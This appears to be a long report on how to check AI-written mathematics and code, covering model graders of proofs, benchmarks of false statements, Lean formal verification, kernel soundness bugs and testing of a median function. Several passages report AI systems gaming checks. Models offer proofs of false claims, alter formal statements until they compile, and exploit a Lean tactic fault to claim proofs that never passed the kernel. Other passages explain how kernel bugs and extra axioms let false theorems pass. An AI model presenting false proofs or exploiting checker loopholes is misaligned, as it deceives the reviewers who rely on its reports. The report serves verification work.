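Asking the same AI system to solve the problem again is a weaker test. For *GTBench*, a benchmark of graph theory problems, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) took 71 wrong answers that five models had given to intermediate problems and reran each problem three times on the model that had got it wrong. All three new answers were also wrong in 50 of the 71 cases, and in 28 of 51 cases on introductory problems. These mistakes are too persistent to be chance, so a different system or a person gives a better second opinion.

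### Model graders on university proofs

Few people have time to rederive every result in a long proof, which makes model graders attractive. *QEDBENCH* is one of the most detailed comparisons of these graders with experts. It has 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics, each with proofs by five models. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts marked each problem and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

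A proof passes if it scores 0.9 or more, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The next table covers three of the graders. The first column of figures and the false alarm rate for DeepSeek-V3 come from the benchmark. The other figures follow from the pass rates the benchmark reports.

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Share of passed proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
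| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

Without any grading, 32.3% of the proofs were flawed, so the best grader only halved that share. Proofs with one small, contained mistake count as flawed, and the miss rate for badly broken proofs may well be lower.

*QEDBENCH* describes DeepSeek-V3 as the closest match to the experts because it passed 72.2% of the proofs, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. But DeepSeek-V3 wrongly passed more proofs and wrongly failed more proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did, and these errors partly cancelled out. A grader's overall pass rate is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

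Some individual grades are hard to defend. When a model failed to produce a proof, its answer was sometimes only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these answers 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave one of them 0.5 for "including the correct problem context and formatting", while noting that it contained no mathematical argument. In other cases it gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. A score can hide a problem that the grader found, so a reviewer should also read the written explanation.

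Nader and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a much older grader, with three experienced university teachers on 11 graduate-level proof problems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On answers to a plain question, kappa averaged 0.68 among the teachers and was 0.50 between the teachers and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o usually accepted too many proofs. It accepted 27% of those by Mistral Large 3, while the teachers accepted 12%, and 36% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the teachers accepted 21%. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, Gemini's answers grew to an average of 7,611 words. GPT-4o then rejected all of them, although the teachers still accepted 18%. These gaps are rough, because with 11 problems a single proof changes a rate by about 9 percentage points. Still, they suggest that length alone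 can affect a grader's verdict.

High accuracy on a test set doesn't prove that a grader follows the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested a crude rule on a public set of human-marked proofs. The rule rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle", accepted the remaining proofs if they contained three hyphens in a row, and rejected everything else. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. A fairer test set would include correct and incorrect proofs from every model and on every topic.

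Experts make marking errors too. Those who marked that set were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so their marks can't reliably show whether a grader is 92% or 97% accurate.

### What a marking scheme or reference solution changes

Olympiad problems come with solutions, and sometimes with a marking scheme that lists the points for each step. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much these help models grade proofs. They collected 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, and when two or more marked the same one, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the model graders' marks and the experts'.

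| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution and also removed most of the overscoring. On average, o3 gave 0.92 points too many when it had only the problem, and almost exactly the right number when it also had both documents.

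However, the experts had used the same marking schemes. Under such a scheme, a solution that stops after a certain step may earn at most 3 points. A model given this rule will land closer to the experts' mark without finding any more errors. The results therefore show that marking schemes help models give partial credit the way people do, but they are weaker evidence that the schemes help models tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

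Other studies support this distinction. Mahdavi and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, for a simple verdict on 204 competition proofs, few of them correct. Adding a marking scheme raised the share of passed proofs that were correct only from 23% to 24%. The wording of the instructions made a far bigger difference. With a general prompt, 18% of the passed proofs were correct. With a stricter prompt designed for olympiad proofs, 58% were correct, but the model also failed 13% of the correct proofs.

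In *QEDBENCH*, GPT-5.2 Pro also marked the proofs with a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The share of flawed proofs it passed fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and its correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67. *QEDBENCH* interprets this as a sign that models largely ignore rubrics, but the experts had used the more lenient rubric, so a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly would also have agreed less with their marks.

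In the newest of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a known number of points. This produced 48 solutions. To measure agreement, they used a version of kappa in which a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

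Two human experts reached 0.76, although they gave the same mark only 58% of the time. The best model stayed below 0.70 with both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and reached 0.53 with neither. Some small models did worse with the extra documents, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution. A new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme, so 0.53 is the more relevant figure for research.

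### Repeated votes

Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict removes random slips. When the grader tends to accept a particular wrong proof, though, voting doesn't help and can make the error more likely. If a grader passes one wrong proof 20% of the time and a more convincing one 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would pass the first only 6% of the time but the second 84% of the time.

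Requiring all five votes to be favourable would cut the second figure to 17%, but a correct proof that passes each vote 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they had a model judge each step of a proof separately and rejected the proof if any step failed. The proofs that passed were more often correct, but the method also rejected many more correct proofs.

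Measured gains from voting are small. Ma and colleagues reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.93 points by combining several runs. Ospanov and colleagues found that, when the graders had both documents, agreement with the experts was about 5% higher with 16 votes than with one. They had set the models to vary little between runs, which left little for voting to correct.

Changing the task helped more. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each defence was, with most of the ratings going to the leading candidates. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method relies on a reference solution, so it can't yet be used to check a proof of something new.

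Graders are more useful for choosing among several proofs than for certifying one. Ma and colleagues had their best grader pick one of 16 solutions to each problem, and experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 out of 7. Always picking the best solution would have averaged 4.62, while the choices of a grader that only marked solutions right or wrong averaged 2.48. An average of 4.14 still means many of the chosen proofs were incomplete.

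### When most candidate proofs are wrong

On a hard problem, an AI system may produce hundreds of attempts, with few or none correct. To test grading in this situation, Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 candidate proofs for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7. Adding a correct solution to the prompt did not fix the grading errors, and neither did taking the majority of five votes. A much weaker model than GPT-5 had written the proofs, so a grader can miss errors in work well below its own level.

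The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as "41/48 = 87.2%", but 41/48 is 85.4%. The error doesn't affect the argument, and any reader could have found it by redoing the division.

The grader missed 7 of 48 wrong proofs, or 14.6%. At that rate, most of the proofs it passes can still be wrong if correct proofs are rare. Suppose 98% of 1,000 candidate proofs are wrong and the grader passes every correct one. It passes the 20 correct proofs and about 143 wrong ones, so 88% of the proofs that pass are wrong. The Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 7% to 27%, which puts this share between 78% and 93%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 48 proofs cover only two problems.

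The grader is still worth using here, since it leaves an expert with 163 proofs to read instead of 1,000.

### Proofs of false statements

A grader may check whether a proof is complete without checking whether the statement is true. In one *QEDBENCH* problem in abstract algebra, the statement to be proved was false. The models supplied proofs anyway, and experts scored them 0 or 0.25, while nearly every model grader gave scores of 0.9. One proof relied on the claim that if a set of polynomials in x and y is closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial, then it consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. The set of all polynomials without a constant term is a counterexample, because it contains both x and y, and only constants divide both.

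The opposite mistake also happened, on a problem about networks with an error in its statement. Some models correctly gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3, the grader, marked the counterexample as valid but took off a quarter of the marks because the task had been to prove the statement. Asking the grader separately whether the statement is true, before showing it any proof, should make both mistakes less likely.

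Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models offer proofs of false statements. They turned competition problems from 2025 into 501 plausible but false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, claimed to prove 28.5% of them. The figure was 38.4% on the 318 problems that were originally proof questions. It was 20.8% when GPT-5 could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. GPT-5 therefore offered false proofs more often on problems it couldn't solve, which may well be the ones a user can't check either.

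Using a model to choose among answers removed only some of the false proofs. When Qwen3-235B produced four answers and picked the one it judged best, its rate of false proofs fell by 8.4 percentage points. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had always picked an honest answer when there was one. An instruction to check the statement first worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, cutting its rate from 70.1% to about 36%.

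Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It tried in 97.7% of cases, although it had also offered proofs of more than half of the false statements. This suggests an easy test, in which a user asks for a proof of a claim in one session and a disproof in another. If the system delivers both, at least one is wrong, and the user knows not to trust either without a closer check.

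Some newer models are far more reliable in this respect. Dekoninck and colleagues run BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. In 168 answers to the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the claim as false 77 times and admitted that it couldn't prove it the other 91 times.

Not every recent model handles false claims well. An answer earns 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for admitting failure, 1 for silently changing the claim and 0 for a false proof. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. In the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. Because Kimi and Gemini scored below 66.7%, some of their answers must have contained false proofs or silently changed the claim.

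These results concern models that write proofs, and they don't show how often the same models would miss an error as graders. But anyone who receives proofs from an AI system can use the same design. They can mix a few claims known to be false into ordinary requests, much like planted errors, and count how many come back with a proof. Any proof of a false claim must be wrong, so they don't have to follow the mathematics to judge it. A system that passes this test can still make a mistake in the proof of a true statement, so users still need to check its proofs.

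## Checking proofs by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. A model grader, by contrast, may give high marks to a wrong proof that reads well. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that someone could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but there are far too many steps. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

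### How a proof assistant works

A checked theorem in Lean involves a formal statement, a formal proof and the kernel, a small program that checks the proof. The following example proves that 0 + n = n for every natural number n:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line is the statement and the other two are the proof. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (n + 1) is (a + n) + 1. Neither rule gives the value of 0 + n directly, so the claim needs a proof.

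The line for 0 covers the case n = 0. There, `rfl` makes the kernel compute both sides and compare them, and both come to 0. The last line proves the case n + 1 from the case n. By the definition of addition, 0 + (n + 1) is (0 + n) + 1. If 0 + n = n, adding one to both sides gives 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. With only `rfl` on this line, Lean would have rejected the proof, because it can't simplify 0 + n by computation when n is unknown.

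Nobody writes long proofs in this much detail. Authors use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps, and they cite earlier results from Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems. An AI system can also write the whole proof. The kernel checks the finished proof the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it, so a faulty tactic normally causes the proof to be rejected rather than a false theorem to be accepted.

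The kernel's rules of logic are unlikely to cause errors. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that Lean's rules are free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory, extended with certain very large infinite sets, is too. A theorem that the kernel has accepted is therefore proved, but a reader still has to check that it is the theorem the accompanying paper claims.

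### Buzzard's four questions

OpenAI released Lean code with many of its 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The following month Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what such code can establish. Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any Lean code that comes with a claimed theorem, especially if an AI system wrote it:

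1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer most of the last three questions, but the first usually needs a person who understands the mathematics. Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail any of these tests, but noted that for many of the papers, nobody had yet done them all.

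### Whether the statement is the intended one

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. It rules out any solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a misstatement of it that looks like this, apart from the choice of letters:

```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be positive fixes it. Requiring only z to be positive would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

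A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim. If the statement is false, the error will show up when somebody tries to prove it, because a false statement has no proof. The misformalisations that go unnoticed are true but easier to prove than the intended theorem.

A theorem becomes too easy to prove if nothing can satisfy its conditions, since anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found such a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, which is the smallest number of steps after which it repeats. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence met the condition and the theorem had a trivial proof.

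Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is therefore true in Lean for all natural numbers a and b. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for these hazards, for contradictory conditions and for counterexamples. They ran them on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and found 398 faults that Lean could confirm. The programs are an easy first check, but these counts don't give an error rate because several versions contain the same problems.

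AI systems can introduce misformalisations while repairing code. If Lean rejects a statement, the system may change it until it compiles, and the result may no longer express the intended theorem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Of the 198 translations that compiled, human reviewers judged at least 54 (27%) to be wrong. Lean's error messages helped the agent get more statements to compile, but nearly half of these additional statements did not preserve the original meaning.

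Newer models do much better at this level. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements. Two older models judged the translations and rejected 54 of those that compiled, but a closer review found only four real errors among them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it partly reviewed its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judges accepted. Still, misformalisation now looks like a much smaller problem for textbook mathematics than for research.

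In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, 31% of formal statements needed revision, compared with 15% of formal proofs. Lean can reject an invalid proof, but it cannot detect that a formal statement differs from the intended one.

### Code that proves something else

Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that some of the formalisations were simply unfinished when they were released. One of the papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The paper's Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

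These 38 papers, 13% of the total, come with Lean code, but the reader still has to judge the main theorem from the written proof. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume too much. Readers also had to rely on the written proofs in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error, none of which came with Lean code.

Even when the code does prove the main theorem, its proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem in Lean is still proved, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

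### Errors in statements written by experts

People misformalise theorems too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) formalised the main theorems of 50 recent papers from that journal, one of the best in pure mathematics. They wrote only the statements, by hand, over ten months, and reviewed each one in depth after writing it for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper.

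They then had AI models audit every file three times, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. They told the models to look for subtle errors, including in the definitions, by trying special cases and by looking for an easy proof or disproof of the statement. The audits found nothing mathematically significant in 32 of the 50 papers. In 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation, which the team fixed before publishing the collection.

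Experts who were looking for errors had therefore passed a flawed statement in 22% of cases. With only 50 statements, the Wilson interval runs from 13% to 35%. The rate may be higher for harder material, because the team started with the papers that were easiest to state. Nobody has reported another misformalisation since the release. By October 2, 2026, 40 of the 50 statements also had accepted proofs, so those 40 are not false, but they could still be too easy.

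In the remaining seven papers, the audits found a condition missing from the published theorem itself. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial. One theorem sets an upper limit on a positive quantity, and the limit includes the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the inequality fails, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A human reader would assume this condition automatically, but Lean requires it to be stated.

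Corrections are routine in Formal Conjectures, a larger collection that consists mainly of open problems. By the same date it contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, but that isn't an error rate either, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain undiscovered errors. Open problems are also the hardest statements to test, since a proof or disproof that would expose a mistake may not arrive for years.

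### Statements that rest on new definitions

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is two lines long, and anyone who knows Lean can see what is wrong with it. Other statements depend on concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define. For example, a November 2026 formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger case. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic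 groups.

Buzzard considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But a mistake that made the list too broad, such as a definition that many groups satisfy instead of one, could still go undetected. A reviewer with limited time should therefore concentrate on errors that would make the theorem easier to prove.

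### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a file, it sends each proof to the kernel. Compiling is usually the simplest of Buzzard's four tests, but a very large project needs a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine Anthropic then provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard ran the code in an isolated sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

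A reviewer should also check that the build includes the files in question. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a project to translate a verified compiler into Lean, an early build seemed to cover everything but had compiled only one file. The audit that revealed this also turned up 1,091 propositions reduced to the trivial statement "True".

Code that compiles today may not compile next year, because Lean changes often. The authors should record the version they used.

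### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

Lean code can compile without proving its theorem. An author can leave a gap in the proof by writing `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. If the axiom is the theorem itself, a one-line proof will compile.

The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes. Most of Mathlib uses only three standard axioms, named `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom needs an explanation. It may be justified, for example if it states an important earlier result that would be too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025) warned in a discussion among Lean users that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

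Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* gives an example of what this command can catch. Researchers at this security company found that Lean gave two different results when asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position. The piece was empty by Lean's logical definition, but the compiled program returned the entire text. A tactic called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on compiled programs, so the researchers could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. They used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed the check marks of a finished proof.

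The kernel was not at fault in this case, because the proof relied on an additional axiom stating that compiled programs give correct results. `#print axioms` listed this axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

A different fault, in Lean versions before 4.20.0, meant that a tactic called `apply?` could report success on a proof that had not gone through the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were false successes that depended on this fault. They expect models trained with rewards for accepted proofs to find any such loophole.

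The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. The user supplies one file with the statement and another with the claimed proof. According to Lean's documentation for the tool, a theorem passes only if its statement is the same as the one in the first file, it uses only axioms the user allows, and the kernel accepts its proof. This answers Buzzard's second and third questions for that theorem. A person still has to check the statement file, but it may be a few lines long instead of millions.

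### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can also have bugs, including soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of something false. People found very few soundness bugs for years, then found several in the summer of 2026, largely because AI models had become good at looking for them.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the July 22 fix and states that comparator was not affected. A more serious bug followed within days. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the code hid an invalid expression there. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced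 the trick to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledges that Comparator did not protect against this bug. Checking the proof with a second kernel should have helped, but a second kernel, like a second reviewer, adds little if it misses the same errors. One alternative, lean4lean, had the same bug because it copied that part of the official kernel's design. The main alternative, nanoda, did inspect the part that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs.

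An OpenAI researcher then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. Lean's developers fixed them and began to build checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

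A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors, so there is also a version in another language, Rust. One command now runs a proof through the official kernel and four other kernels. This doesn't yet work well for the largest projects, which have tens of millions of lines.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner recalls that in November people used con-leche, which he created, to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to. The known bugs also required unusual code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, and ordinary mathematical proofs have no reason to contain such code. A reader who has run several up-to-date kernels can worry much less about a bug in all of them than about an error in the statement being proved, where experts made mistakes in 11 of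 50 cases.

*The Footprint Moved*, a page on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, found the same pattern in a small audit. It applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the site had cited as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### Proofs that rest on numerical code

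Many published proofs depend on a computation that no proof assistant has checked. For example, a program may verify thousands of inequalities that the written argument needs. The proof then holds only if the program calculates the right quantities and covers every case.

In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (August 2026), Fan Zheng examined one such program line by line and reported 11 defects that affect the proof. The program supports a result, published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025, that is used in research on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The defects included a test that was five times too weak, two regions that the program should have covered but skipped, and an equation with two signs reversed. The journal version corrected none of the 11 defects.

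The program used exact fractions, so rounding did not cause the errors. Some of the quantities it calculated were the wrong ones, and running it again would give the same output. Zheng's findings show that the published computation does not prove the theorem, though they do not refute the theorem itself. GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the search. Zheng confirmed each defect in the original source and also checked the numerical ones with exact calculations.

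A Lean proof would have had to show that the regions cover the whole domain and that each test implies the inequality it supports. If a region were missing, Lean's kernel would reject the proof.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines fast solvers with Lean to prove that control systems, such as those in robots, stay within safe limits. In one example, a quantity must be positive at every point of a circle. Testing sample points can't establish that, since the quantity might be negative between them, and the only suitable solver stopped without a result after 30 seconds. An AI agent then proved in Lean that the quantity was positive. On the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, two terms add up to at least 1, a third is at least −0.7 and the last is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3.

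Their system verified 81 of 105 such problems, including 22 that the solvers alone could not verify. The other 24 remained unresolved, which doesn't mean that the systems in those problems are unsafe.

### What formalisation costs

Writing a formal proof takes far less effort than it used to. The projects below show this clearly, though they differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Project | Who wrote the code | Time |
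|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, 500,000 lines | People | About 20 work-years |
| 50 *Annals* statements, without proofs | People | Ten months |
| A result in mathematical physics | AI, guided by one mathematician | Ten days |
| Two research papers by Taylor and a colleague | AI, with some human guidance | Within a month |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines | AI | 11 days |

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the physics project and several others. The two papers are from Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Taylor had little programming experience, but a Lean course with about 10 hours of classes was enough preparation to check later that the AI had formalised the papers correctly. A mathematician who wants to do the same needs a subscription to a leading AI model and some time to learn to read Lean. More than a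 dozen of Taylor's colleagues have now formalised their own papers.

Axiom announced in November 2026, in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, that it had formalised a 7,500-page work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 per page. Someone still has to check the definitions and statements, and AI has reduced that work much less than the work of formalising. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but fear that doing it as quickly as possible would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage.

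### What a proof assistant can't check

Some mathematics can't yet be stated in Lean because the definitions are missing. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers that the *Annals* published between 2020 and mid-2026 by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. For 30 of them, writing the definitions would be a major research project. Theorems in symplectic geometry, Lie theory and several other fields often can't be stated yet. More should become possible to state as libraries grow, although somebody will have to review the new definitions.

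Vague writing is a separate obstacle. Papers on differential equations may refer to a "solution" without specifying which of several definitions applies. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask the authors which one they meant. An AI system that formalises such a paper has to choose a definition, and the kernel will accept a proof for whichever one the system chooses.

Many claims in a report aren't mathematical, and Lean can't check those. It can prove that a car with constant braking force stops after v² / (2μg) metres, but not that μ is 0.7 on a particular road or that the driver brakes at once. It can't check whether a cited study supports a sentence or whether someone made up a dataset. In the sign-up example, Lean could prove the correct formula for the standard error from the assumption that visitors act independently, but not how many visitors signed up.

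## Checking code

A reviewer can run a program, which makes code easier to check than a citation or a written proof. But each run covers only one input, and most programs have to handle far more inputs than anyone can try. The table lists six checks, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Check | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|
| Reading | The method looks right to someone who understands the task |
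| Running it once | The program starts, and finishes on that input |
| Example tests | The answers are right for the chosen inputs |
| Tests of general properties | The answers obey a rule on many generated inputs |
| Comparison with a slow, simple version | Both versions agree on many generated inputs |
| Formal verification | The program meets a written specification on every input that the specification covers |

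### Six checks on a median function

The invented sign-up report took its completion times from this function:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

A median function might fail only on lists of even length, returning 3 instead of 2.5 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. A reader can find the mistake by considering an even number of values, but the code contains no hint to do so. Running the function once on 3, 5 and 9 doesn't reveal the mistake, because it returns the correct answer, 5.

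Suppose the function comes with two example tests:

```python
assert median([3, 5, 9]) == 5
assert median([7]) == 7
```

Both tests pass, and each executes every line of the function, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of lines that the tests execute) would report 100%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that code is correct.

A property test generates many inputs and checks a rule that every correct answer must follow, so nobody has to work out the answers. For example, shuffling the values shouldn't change the median, adding 10 to every value should add 10 to it, and it should never lie outside the range of the values. The faulty function obeys all three rules. But changing the sign of every value should also change the sign of the median, and here the function fails. It returns 3 for 1, 2, 3 and 4, and −2 for −1, −2, −3 and −4. This code tests the rule on random lists:

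```python
import random
for _ in range(1000):
    xs = [random.randint(-100, 100) for _ in range(random.randint(1, 20))]
    assert median([-x for x in xs]) == -median(xs), xs
```

About half of the lists have an even length, so the test will almost certainly fail within the first ten or so. If all the lists had odd lengths, it would never fail.

Properties can also be too weak. The ordinary average obeys all four rules, so a function that returned the average instead of the median would pass. Comparing the function with a slow but simple version catches both mistakes:

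```python
def slow_median(values):
    rest = list(values)
    while len(rest) > 2:
        rest.remove(min(rest))
        rest.remove(max(rest))
    return sum(rest) / len(rest)
```

This version removes the smallest and largest values until one or two remain, then averages what is left. It would be far too slow for a million values, but small inputs are enough here. There are only 340 lists of one to four whole numbers from 0 to 3, and a computer can compare the two functions on all of them instantly. They first disagree on the list [0, 1], where the original returns 1 and the slow version returns 0.5.

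Formal verification would cover every list, but it shows only that the code meets its specification. Under one common definition, at least half of the values are no larger than the median and at least half are no smaller. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, every number from 2 to 3 satisfies this definition, including 3 itself. The faulty function meets the definition on every non-empty list, so a proof assistant would accept a proof that it is correct. The specification also has to require the average of the two middle values for lists of even length.

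### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches bugs. A program makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived and the tests have missed the change. The share of mutants that survive is the tests' miss rate for planted bugs.

With the two example tests above, four mutants of the median function give these results:

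| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip the sorting | Survives, because 3, 5, 9 is already in order |
| Divide the length by 3 instead of 2 | Survives, because a list of three gives the same position |
| Take the next item along | A test fails |
| Use `(len(ordered) - 1) // 2` as the position | Survives |

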